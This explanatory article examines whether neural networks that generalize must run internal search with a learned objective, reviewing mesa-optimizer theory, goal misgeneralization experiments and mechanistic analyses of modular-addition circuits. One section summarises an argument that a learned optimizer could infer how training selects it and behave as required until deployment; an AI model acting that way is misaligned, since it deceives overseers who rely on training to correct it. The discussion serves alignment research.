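# Generalization to New Inputs Without Goal-Directed Search in Trained Neural Networks

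## What correct answers on new inputs can and cannot show

In machine learning, generalization means performing well on inputs that were not used in training. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the network scores well on a set of examples. If it also answers correctly on examples outside that set, it has learned more than a lookup table. Researchers disagree about what it has learned instead. Some in AI safety have taken broad generalization as a sign that a network searches for outputs that score well under an objective of its own, and they worry that this objective may differ from the one its designers intended.

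Correct answers on new inputs do not, on their own, show whether a program found them by goal-directed search. A program that does long addition lines up the digits, adds each column from the right and carries where necessary. A route planner takes a road map and two towns, generates candidate routes, adds up the length of each and keeps the shortest. Both give correct answers on inputs that nobody has typed in before. The adder does this by following the same fixed steps whatever the numbers are, without comparing possible sums, while the planner uses a criterion, length, to choose among candidates.

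The planner uses *search*, which means it generates or compares candidate outputs, plans or actions at run time and keeps those that score well. It scores them against a *represented objective*, one that a system encodes internally and uses to evaluate candidates or outcomes. The adder does not search and has no represented objective. In a neural network, the counterpart of the adder is a *generalizing algorithm*, a computation stored in the weights that gives correct outputs for a whole class of inputs, including unseen ones. A *circuit* is the part of a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input) that carries out an identified computation.

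### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced most of the vocabulary for this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches over weights, but a trained network is one only if it runs such a search itself. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A plainer name is *learned optimizer*.

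Under the definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on its input-output behaviour. The accompanying example is a bottle cap, which holds water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed it. Image classifiers are similar, since training optimizes them for low error but they do not, in general, optimize anything themselves.

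*Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, an earlier post by Filan, used the cap, with credit to Abram Demski, as a counterexample to definitions that call a system an optimizer whenever some quantity ends up much higher than it would without the system. Filan's other counterexample is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine what else the liver could do that would make him much richer, yet it seems wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance. He wanted a definition that one could check by reading an algorithm, without running it, but he wrote in a later review of the post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. Their definition easily separates adders from route planners, but a network with millions of weights can be a borderline case.

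A network that picks from a fixed set of answers computes a score, called a *logit*, for each answer and outputs the answer with the highest one. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, discusses a small game-playing network in which this final step is the only selection, and everything before it amounts to a simple heuristic about where to move. He sees no reason to model such a network as an optimizer. That seems right, because if picking the highest score counted as search, nearly every classifier would be an optimizer and the term would distinguish very little.

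### Base, learned and behavioural objectives

"Objective" also has three meanings here. The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses to select weights. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, it is generally the expected total reward. The *learned objective*, or mesa-objective, is the criterion that a learned optimizer uses to select its own outputs. Programmers never write it down, and a network that does not search has none. The *behavioural objective* is the one a system appears to pursue, inferred from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it more exactly as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from actions.

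Even a brick has a behavioural objective, as the same paper points out, if only the trivial one that gives 1 for doing what the brick does and 0 for anything else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse on a grid with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so random wandering looks exactly like optimal pursuit of the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. Even without accepting that conclusion, one can accept that a stretch of behaviour usually fits several goals.

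Evan Hubinger gave a less contrived example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, and its behavioural objective was plainly to win. Hubinger guessed that the system contained a grab bag of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective. Training had kept those heuristics because they won games. He warned against going from "it looks like it's trying to win" to "it must actually be trying to win".

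### From correct answers to a general rule

Researchers writing on this topic tend to conflate five claims: that the network is right on unseen inputs, that it has a general rule, that it searches, that it represents an objective, and that this objective is misaligned, or different from the intended one. Each claim after the first requires evidence beyond what supports the previous one.

Recent writing still contrasts optimization with memorization and leaves out programs like the adder, which memorizes no sums, fits in a few lines of code, and optimizes nothing. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains learned optimizers by saying that a model facing a wide variety of inputs may do better to search for a good answer by planning than to memorize a good output for each situation. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) says that pressure towards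 compression favours optimization algorithms over lookup tables. The 2019 paper did leave room for programs like the adder. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on that game need not produce a searcher.

The usual evidence for the opening claim is a test on *held-out inputs*, which researchers leave out of training but draw from the same distribution as the training inputs. Passing such a test rules out a bare lookup table, but it does not show which rule the network uses. A network might pass by answering as it would for the most similar training example, or by using a *shortcut rule*, which matches the intended rule on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. *Deep Learning for Physicists* mentions a cat-and-dog classifier for which "white means dog" worked on the training data. A photograph of a white cat would expose the mistake, but new photographs from the same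 collection would not.

The white cats in that example are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Longer strings and rearranged game levels are also OOD. To show that a network has the intended rule, researchers need either OOD inputs on which the rival rules give different answers or a circuit that they can interpret and show to produce the network's answers.

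The distinction matters for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early and becomes accurate on held-out inputs much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term. In the paper's best-known run, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) learned division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. It trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

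The curve is striking, but it comes from a held-out test on a finite table, so it gives only limited support to some writers' suggestion that grokking could produce learned optimizers. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, and every symbol in the test has already appeared in dozens of training equations. The network has no symbol for anything above 96, so it can't be tested on larger numbers. This test is weaker than an OOD test or one that holds out a structured part of the table instead of random cells. Filling in the blanks is still an achievement, because on one of the more complicated formulas in the same study, networks memorized up to 95% of the table and never got the rest right.

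The delay is not evidence of search either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Computing a fitted weighted sum at run time involves no search over candidates.

### From a general rule to a misaligned objective

Correct answers on new inputs are weak evidence that a network searches. On AXRP, Hubinger described the problem as one of identification, since a model that optimizes internally and a model made of heuristics can behave identically throughout training. They may behave differently on new inputs, which makes out-of-distribution tests informative, but a good enough fixed rule also passes those tests. For decisive evidence, researchers would have to find activations inside the network that represent candidate plans or outcomes, find a comparison among them, and show that changing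 the scores changes the output. Learned search can exist, and researchers may already have found an example. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with an internal planning process and a learned estimate of how good each action is, and presents it as a genuine mesa-optimizer.

Any search uses some criterion, but identifying that criterion and how much of the system's behaviour it governs takes further evidence. The route planner's criterion is easy to check, because replacing length with tolls makes the same search return the cheapest route. Finding something that looks like an objective is not enough to identify the criterion. Filan gave Hubinger the example of a maze program in which the variable "my_utility" rewards long paths and the variable "my_maximizer" minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Anyone who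 read the labels but not the operations would get its objective backwards, and Hubinger agreed that tools for inspecting networks could mislead in the same way.

Search may also be confined to part of a system. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett imagines an agent governed by a list of if-then rules, some of which call powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Search happens only inside such subroutines, not in the rules that determine when to call them. Hubinger objected in the comments that this is still optimization, with a switch statement setting the objective. Barnett replied that one could equally describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever its source code outputs. Barnett has the stronger argument here, because we can't use an objective that only restates the program to predict anything we couldn't already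 predict from the program.

Misalignment is visible only where the intended and learned objectives would lead to different actions. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail altogether. An agent that reliably reaches the red objects has the wrong behavioural objective, but this doesn't show whether it has a wrong *represented* objective, since a fixed rule of moving towards red would produce much the same path.

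Each claim in the sequence therefore doesn't strictly depend on the one before it. A system can competently do the wrong thing without any internal search. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors made this point in the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, saying that the central claim was that a system's goals generally differ from its reward, and that the claim that agents are well described as optimizers could be dropped. The paper assumes that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but acknowledges in a footnote that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient.

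### When a network fails on new inputs

In a *capability failure*, a system no longer does anything competent, whereas in *goal misgeneralization* it stays competent but appears to pursue an unintended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed that bot, and it kept losing reward.

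Their definition requires the model to be able to do the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task. It also requires the model's behaviour to fit some other goal but not the intended one. They state that the model need not represent a goal internally, so the term describes behaviour and does not imply search.

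The two failures cannot always be told apart. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is difficult in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. If a classifier labels a white cat "dog", it may be unable to recognize cats, or it may be competently applying a rule about colour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and that the field has no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

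The difference matters in practice because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two internal models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. A better model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it could also make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

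Two questions remain to be answered with evidence. The first is what a network's success on new inputs shows about the computation inside it. The second is which failures point to a misaligned learned goal, and which point only to a missing ability or a wrong rule.

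## Theoretical arguments linking good generalization to internal search

The main theoretical reason to expect a network that generalizes to use search is that search can work out what to do in each situation as it arises, while a fixed set of rules has to cover every situation in advance. Hubinger and colleagues developed this idea into two arguments, one about task diversity and one about program length.

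### Diverse tasks and the toy model

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits the work of finding a good policy. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits can single out one policy from 1,024. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network, or the trained network can do it at run time by searching for a good action.

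*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) suggests that for most networks of its time, most of the optimization happened during training, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. The exceptions were chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs used a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. These games branch so much that most positions are new. A program that searches can analyze the position it faces, while training has to find heuristics that also work in positions that never came up during training.

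Their toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits to spend in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The trained network contributes x bits of its own to each instance by searching at run time, and producing a network that can do this costs training f(x) bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into direct tuning, which training has to spread over all N instances. Each instance therefore receives this many bits:

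(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training picks the x that maximizes this total while keeping f(x) no greater than P. The last term, x, is not divided by N because the network can devote its whole search to whichever instance it faces.

Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x, so that training uses ten bits to produce each bit of search. The network can then have between 0 and 100 bits of search. At 100 bits, none of the 1,000 remain for tuning.

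| Number of instances (N) | Bits per instance with no search (x = 0) | Bits per instance with full search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

Training does best by tuning everything directly when there are 5 instances. With 100, direct tuning gives each instance only 10 bits, and search does much better. The switch comes at N = 10 because training uses 10 bits to produce one bit of search.

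This result assumes that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. If each pair counts as an instance, search comes out ahead in the model, by 100 bits to less than a tenth of a bit. But one rule gives the right answer for every pair, so any tuning that improves the rule improves all the answers together. N is therefore effectively 1, and no search comes out ahead, by 1,000 bits to 100.

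Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition of N is somewhat vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They suggest holding N constant at every level but one. This doesn't solve the problem, because one still has to know how much of the tuning for one instance carries over to the next. That amounts to asking whether the task has a general rule, and the model is built on the assumption that it doesn't.

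A second assumption is that f(x) hardly depends on the environment, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. That may hold for the search procedure alone, but useful search also needs knowledge of the particular environment, such as which moves are legal and what they lead to. Training has to supply that knowledge too, and more varied environments may require more of it. The paper calls the model a toy with many questionable simplifications, and claims only to sketch a tendency towards learned optimizers in sufficiently diverse environments.

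### Compression

The other argument is about program length. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can encode a complicated policy in a very short program. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A fairly short program that finds paths through mazes in general could replace a long list of every turn. If training selects for short programs, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

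Compression gives a good reason to doubt that a network has memorized a large task. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from an agent foundations fellowship, notes that even the most efficiently encoded table grows as it gains entries. With enough inputs, a program that computes the function will be shorter, but that program need not search. The 2019 paper's concession about tic-tac-toe applies here, since a few simple rules are also a compressed policy.

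Compression favours search only if the search program is shorter than every fixed rule that performs equally well. This is plausible for mazes, where no obvious formula gives the exit, but much less plausible for addition. A program that searched for sums would have to generate candidates and check each one, and the simplest way to check a sum is to do the addition.

Even finding paths may require less search than the maze example suggests. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to output the shortest path between two nodes in networks of up to ten nodes. Accuracy reached 99.42% on test networks, none of which appeared in training. The first layer appeared to give each link a position in an abstract space, where links that were close in the network tended to be close too. The second layer picked out links touching the current node and links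 touching the destination, and the model seemed to choose the next step that was closest to the destination in that space. The researchers found no evidence of the standard method, which builds up shortest distances step by step.

Cohen and colleagues then wrote this method as an ordinary program, which scored 99.32% on the same test. The similar score is some evidence that the network uses this method, though two different algorithms could both score this well. If their account is right, the network is a borderline case of search, because it compares possible next steps by a criterion, distance, but doesn't lay out alternative routes and compare their lengths.

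### From grokking to an optimizer

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* (2022), a LessWrong post by orthonormal, describes how training might produce a learned optimizer. It begins by explaining grokking in small networks. A network memorizes first because it can store examples through one small change at a time, whereas a general solution needs several parts to work together. Once further memorization gains little, regularization, which pushes towards simpler networks, starts to favour circuits that cover many examples at once. Training then replaces the memorized answers with the general circuit.

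The post illustrates this with an AI that predicts the night sky as seen from planets in ten thousand star systems. At first it identifies the system and replays a memorized history. Later it learns to use epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, so it no longer has to store the shape of each planet's path. Then it learns Kepler's laws, which reduce storage further and let it predict the sky in a system it has never seen.

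The argument's next example is a reinforcement learner that has memorized a very complex optimal policy. An optimizer that finds regularities in the environment and uses them to make plans would be much simpler than the memorized policy. At first it might match that policy only in a few straightforward situations, but using it there still makes the network simpler if the memorized policy for those situations is more complex than the optimizer plus the description of when to use it. A more powerful optimizer can match the policy in more situations, so it gains more control.

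Here the argument moves from "a simpler general circuit replaces memorization" to "the simpler circuit is an optimizer", but it compares the optimizer only with memorization and leaves out fixed rules like the adder. Suppose the memorized answers for some set of situations take 500 units of complexity, an optimizer takes 200, and the description of when to use it takes 50. Replacing the memorized answers with the optimizer saves 250 units. A fixed rule that took 100 units and worked in the same situations, with the same 50-unit description, would save 350, so the same pressure would select the rule.

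None of the post's earlier examples involves search either. One can calculate a planet's position from Kepler's laws without comparing candidate positions. Another example is the *induction head*, a circuit in language models that finds earlier appearances of the current word and directs attention to whatever followed them. This fixed procedure works on text the model has never seen.

The post's warning about deception depends on this unsupported step, because a circuit that adds numbers has no preferences to conceal. The post argues that an optimizer's preferences would be arbitrary outside the situations where it had matched the optimal policy. If the optimizer also performed far better than the circuits it replaced, it would have spare capacity, and might work out how training was selecting it and behave as training required until deployment.

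Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, objected to an earlier step in the comments, arguing that the grokking work doesn't provide a mechanism because the experiments that produce grokking differ materially from the training of large language models. He thought the work hinted at something more fundamental, namely that simple, general solutions often exist but need many components to align before they work, and that regularization favours them once there is enough data. He also cited evidence that the delay before generalization often disappears when researchers limit the size of a network's weights sufficiently. Chan's version is more defensible, and it gives a reason to expect general circuits without implying that they search.

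### The cost of search at run time

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) challenges the compression argument more directly. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error. Vendrov objects that a program's length doesn't indicate how long it takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it would need about 10²⁵ shuffles on average to sort a list of 25 different items.

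A neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation or memory it uses to generate and reject candidates can't go toward a better direct policy. He doesn't think gradient descent selects for short programs strongly enough to make up for this disadvantage. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, favours small weights, which may not be the same as favouring a short description.

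Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure towards short descriptions to favour learned optimizers and pressure towards short running times to disfavour them. They noted that evolution had to specify the brain indirectly, through DNA, which may have forced it to find compact designs. Deep learning sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck, so humans are a weaker precedent for learned optimizers than they first appear.

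The argument that search takes too much computation has limits. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for finishing early, so search that fits within the available computation is a disadvantage only if the same computation could do something more useful. Vendrov accepts that search may work better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomized mazes. He also exempts control systems such as thermostats. A thermostat represents a target temperature and acts on the difference between it and the current temperature, without considering any alternatives. So even if Vendrov is right about search, a network could still contain something like a goal.

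John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that critics were picturing an unusually wasteful kind of search, one that generates whole plans and throws most of them away. Someone planning a grocery trip instead looks first for a free slot in the calendar, because time is scarce, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. Wentworth calls this technique *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which passages to explore first.

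Wentworth adds that such guides tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a system can reuse them across goals. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones, and a system can apply a single stored search procedure to each. Both make search more efficient for a system that faces many different problems.

In the comments under Wentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A*, a path-finding algorithm that uses estimated distances to decide where to look. He thought the point about smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their own results back into themselves, and so not to transformers.

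Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. Wentworth had claimed that a policy needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov asked why, if that were true, researchers couldn't shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice they managed about a factor of two before performance dropped dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that even if only half the directions in weight space were free, the region of suitable weights would be very large. He also had some mathematical hints that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, which Vendrov said would be a crux for him. But even a perfect equivalence would only restore the preference for short programs, and a short program can be a fixed rule rather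 than a search.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "search". Wentworth uses it for any process that takes a problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter, pointed out that this definition seems to include the matrix calculation that fits a line to data, which produces the best line directly without comparing it with others. Someone could therefore accept much of Wentworth's case and still doubt that trained networks compare candidate solutions.

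Recent work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, suggests that search can require less of a transformer than Vendrov's argument implies. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They concluded from the networks' internal activity that each layer works on all the nodes in parallel, storing for each node a set of nodes reachable from it. If A's set contains B and B's set contains C, the next layer can add C to A's set. The number of nodes a network can search this way grows exponentially with its number of layers.

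*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for depth-first search, which follows one path until it hits a dead end and then backs up. Two layers are enough to run it efficiently, and each further layer doubles how far ahead the network can check before every move. The paper also proves that a simplified form of gradient descent can find the two-layer solution. The training data in that proof consists of step-by-step records of the search, so the result shows that a transformer can learn search from demonstrations, but not whether training would produce search without them.

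### Knowing the options and their consequences

Search generalizes only if the system accurately judges which options are available, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. A route planner with an outdated map may send a driver to a bridge that has since collapsed, and searching more thoroughly won't help. The toy model leaves out this difficulty because it treats each bit of search as a bit of real improvement. On unfamiliar inputs, a learned optimizer could be wrong about all three, and a robust heuristic might do better.

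One reply is that any system which succeeds at enough different goals must already know a good deal about consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. They consider an agent in a finite environment that it can observe completely. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

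√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals and about 0.07 for goals with 101. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't pursue together. Its first action shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down p. No such method works for an agent that only has to achieve immediate results. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

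This strong result about knowledge provides little evidence of search. Richens and colleagues state that it proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The proof applies however the agent works internally, so it would also cover an enormous table of good responses. Someone could extract the same probabilities by querying the table cleverly enough, even though the table does no planning.

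*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to agents that see only part of their environment. It shows that good average performance on suitable families of prediction tasks requires memory and an internal state that supports predictions. The structure an agent needs depends on the tasks. These works do not prove the more ambitious claim that anything that behaves like an agent must have the internal structure of one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a research project on that question that was too short to find and prove such a theorem.

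### Diverse, branching tasks

Search may still be the best solution when a task branches in many directions and no short rule covers the branches. In an artificial game from the online discussion of the toy model, two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a hash function, a standard scrambling procedure in cryptography, replaces the string with a new one. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 in binary after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no evident pattern for a heuristic to exploit, so playing well seems to require trying out the continuations. Most realistic tasks have far more structure. The game also shows only that search can be necessary, not that training would find it, because a network would first have to learn the hash function.

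Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that agents in the real world often face problems for which they couldn't have memorized a response, and that if failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving. Novelty does rule out memorized answers, but it doesn't rule out general rules such as addition, which works on sums a system has never seen. The pressure therefore favours search only where available rules can't handle the new problems.

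Experiments by Saparov and colleagues test how much diversity is enough. They trained one transformer on 883 million examples from randomly generated graphs. Most of these examples required looking only one or two steps ahead, so simple heuristics often worked. The transformer did poorly on problems that required looking five steps ahead, although its training had included some. They trained another transformer on graphs designed to make heuristics useless, with short and long look-aheads equally common, and it was nearly perfect on every test. When they limited training to 12 steps of look-ahead, the network also handled 13 and 14, but not more.

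Although the random graphs were extremely varied, variety alone didn't produce robust search. The networks also needed to train on plenty of examples where simpler rules failed. They had more trouble learning the task at all as the graphs got larger, and adding parameters didn't solve this. These results come from small transformers on one kind of problem, so they don't settle what much larger models learn. But they make it hard to infer search from the diversity of a training set, as the toy model suggests one could.

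The successful networks explored many nodes that were not on the final path, which is search in the usual computer-science sense. But each problem specified the destination, so finding this procedure inside a network would not show a preference for particular outcomes that persists across problems.

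## Networks taken apart: modular addition

Modular addition is probably the task where researchers can most completely explain how a trained network gets new inputs right. They can write the network's rule as a formula, find that rule in the weights, and predict which wrong answers will score second-best. This makes the task a good test of whether a network needs search to generalize.

In the experiments that introduced grokking, Power and colleagues found that a network must train on some minimum share of the table to generalize at all. They also found that regularization makes networks generalize sooner, as Gromov notes in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Weight decay worked especially well. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that contribute little shrink toward zero.

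Those experiments didn't show what the networks had learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found out by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Networks with other random starting weights and other prime moduli behaved the same way.

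### Addition as rotation

The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours, where the number a sits at an angle of 2πa/113. Adding b turns the hand forward by b hours. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so 100 + 20 lands on 7, the right answer modulo 113.

The network uses several such clocks, which run at different speeds. On a clock of frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves the hand k hours, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Only six frequencies are appreciably present in the network's input weights, and the later parts of the network make significant use of just five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

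The computation has four steps:

1. The input weights convert a and b into the cosine and sine of their angles, which are the coordinates of two points on each circle.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these coordinates together and combines the products using two standard identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The results are the coordinates of the sum.
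3. The output weights store cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. They use a third identity to give each answer the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the scores from the five frequencies.

For the correct answer, a+b−c is zero or a multiple of 113, so the cosine is 1 on every clock. A single clock would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is almost a full turn away from the correct one and scores 0.998, but it scores lower on the other four clocks. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for an answer that is 1 too high.

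These steps are the same for every pair of numbers, so once training had found the right waves, the network didn't need to store the individual sums.

### A worked example

The same mechanism is easier to calculate by hand in a smaller network. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights followed a cosine wave across the numbers 0 to 22, and its output weights followed another cosine of the same frequency. The output wave's phase (how far it is shifted sideways) was twice the input wave's. Together, the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies.

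Each neuron adds its weights for the two inputs and passes the total through an activation function, a fixed curve that makes the network nonlinear. If the function squares the total, the neuron computes (cos A + cos B)². Expanding this gives the term 2 cos A cos B, so the network can get the products it needs using only addition and squaring.

He and colleagues proved what the logits must be when the activation is the square, the neurons are spread evenly over the frequencies, and their phases balance. For inputs x and y and a possible answer j, the logit is

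(aN/2) × [−1 + (p/2 if j = x+y) + (p/4 if j = 2x) + (p/4 if j = 2y)]

where p is the modulus, N is the number of neurons per frequency, a is a scale that all neurons share, and the equalities hold modulo p. With p = 23, the inputs 3 and 5 give these scores:

| Answer | Calculation | Score, in units of aN/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (3 + 5) | −1 + 11.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 (3 + 3) | −1 + 5.75 | 4.75 |
| 10 (5 + 5) | −1 + 5.75 | 4.75 |
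| Each of the other 20 | −1 | −1 |

The runners-up come from the way the neurons multiply. At each frequency, the useful part of their output is cos²(w(x−y)/2) × cos(w(x+y−j)), which equals

½ cos(w(x+y−j)) + ¼ cos(w(2x−j)) + ¼ cos(w(2y−j))

So the term for the correct answer comes with two others, each half as strong, that peak at double the first input and double the second. Summed over the 11 frequencies, each cosine gives 11 where its argument is zero and −½ everywhere else. For answer 8, the total is 5.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 5.25 in units of aN, or 10.5 in the units of the table.

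The echoes do no harm if the scale is large enough. When the unit aN/2 equals 1, the standard conversion from logits to probabilities gives answer 8 a probability of about 99.3%. For 4 + 4, the signal and both echoes coincide, and answer 8 scores 22.

The pattern of wrong answers helps identify the mechanism. We wouldn't expect a lookup table to rank 6 and 10 second. A process that worked its way towards the right number would probably favour 7 and 9, but the formula gives those two numbers the same score as 20.

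### Breaking and rebuilding the circuit

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the waves in its weights or whether they are only a by-product. They used ablation, which means deleting or overwriting part of a network and measuring the effect. Their main measure was loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct answers. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, and deleting all five left the network doing no better than chance. Deleting everything except these five frequencies lowered the already tiny loss by 70%.

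They also tested the link between the neurons and the output. By their account, the output depends on only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy.

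The damage shows that the network depends on these frequencies, but it might depend on something else as well. The improvements are more informative because the network does better with everything else removed, which makes it unlikely that an undiscovered mechanism also helps produce the answers.

He and colleagues replaced a network's activation function after training and changed nothing else. The network had trained with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 when the replacement was the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential. It fell to 0.041 with x and to 0.036 with x³. Guessing would give about 0.043.

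Their explanation starts from the fact that ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. Because the phases balance, the x terms cancel across the neurons and the |x| terms remain. ReLU can therefore be replaced by any function with a strong enough part that is symmetric around zero, which rules out x and x³ because they have no such part.

This network had trained on the full table, so the swap gives strong evidence about its mechanism but none about generalization. Answers stored one by one would depend on the curve the network trained with, and there is no obvious reason they would still be correct after the swap.

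Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, extracted the rule from networks that did not generalize. These networks had 256 neurons and trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with 30% of the training labels wrong. They scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop took only the frequency and phases of the strongest waves in each neuron's weights and built a new network from ideal waves with those values. The new networks averaged 95.8% on the held-out pairs across 15 random seeds.

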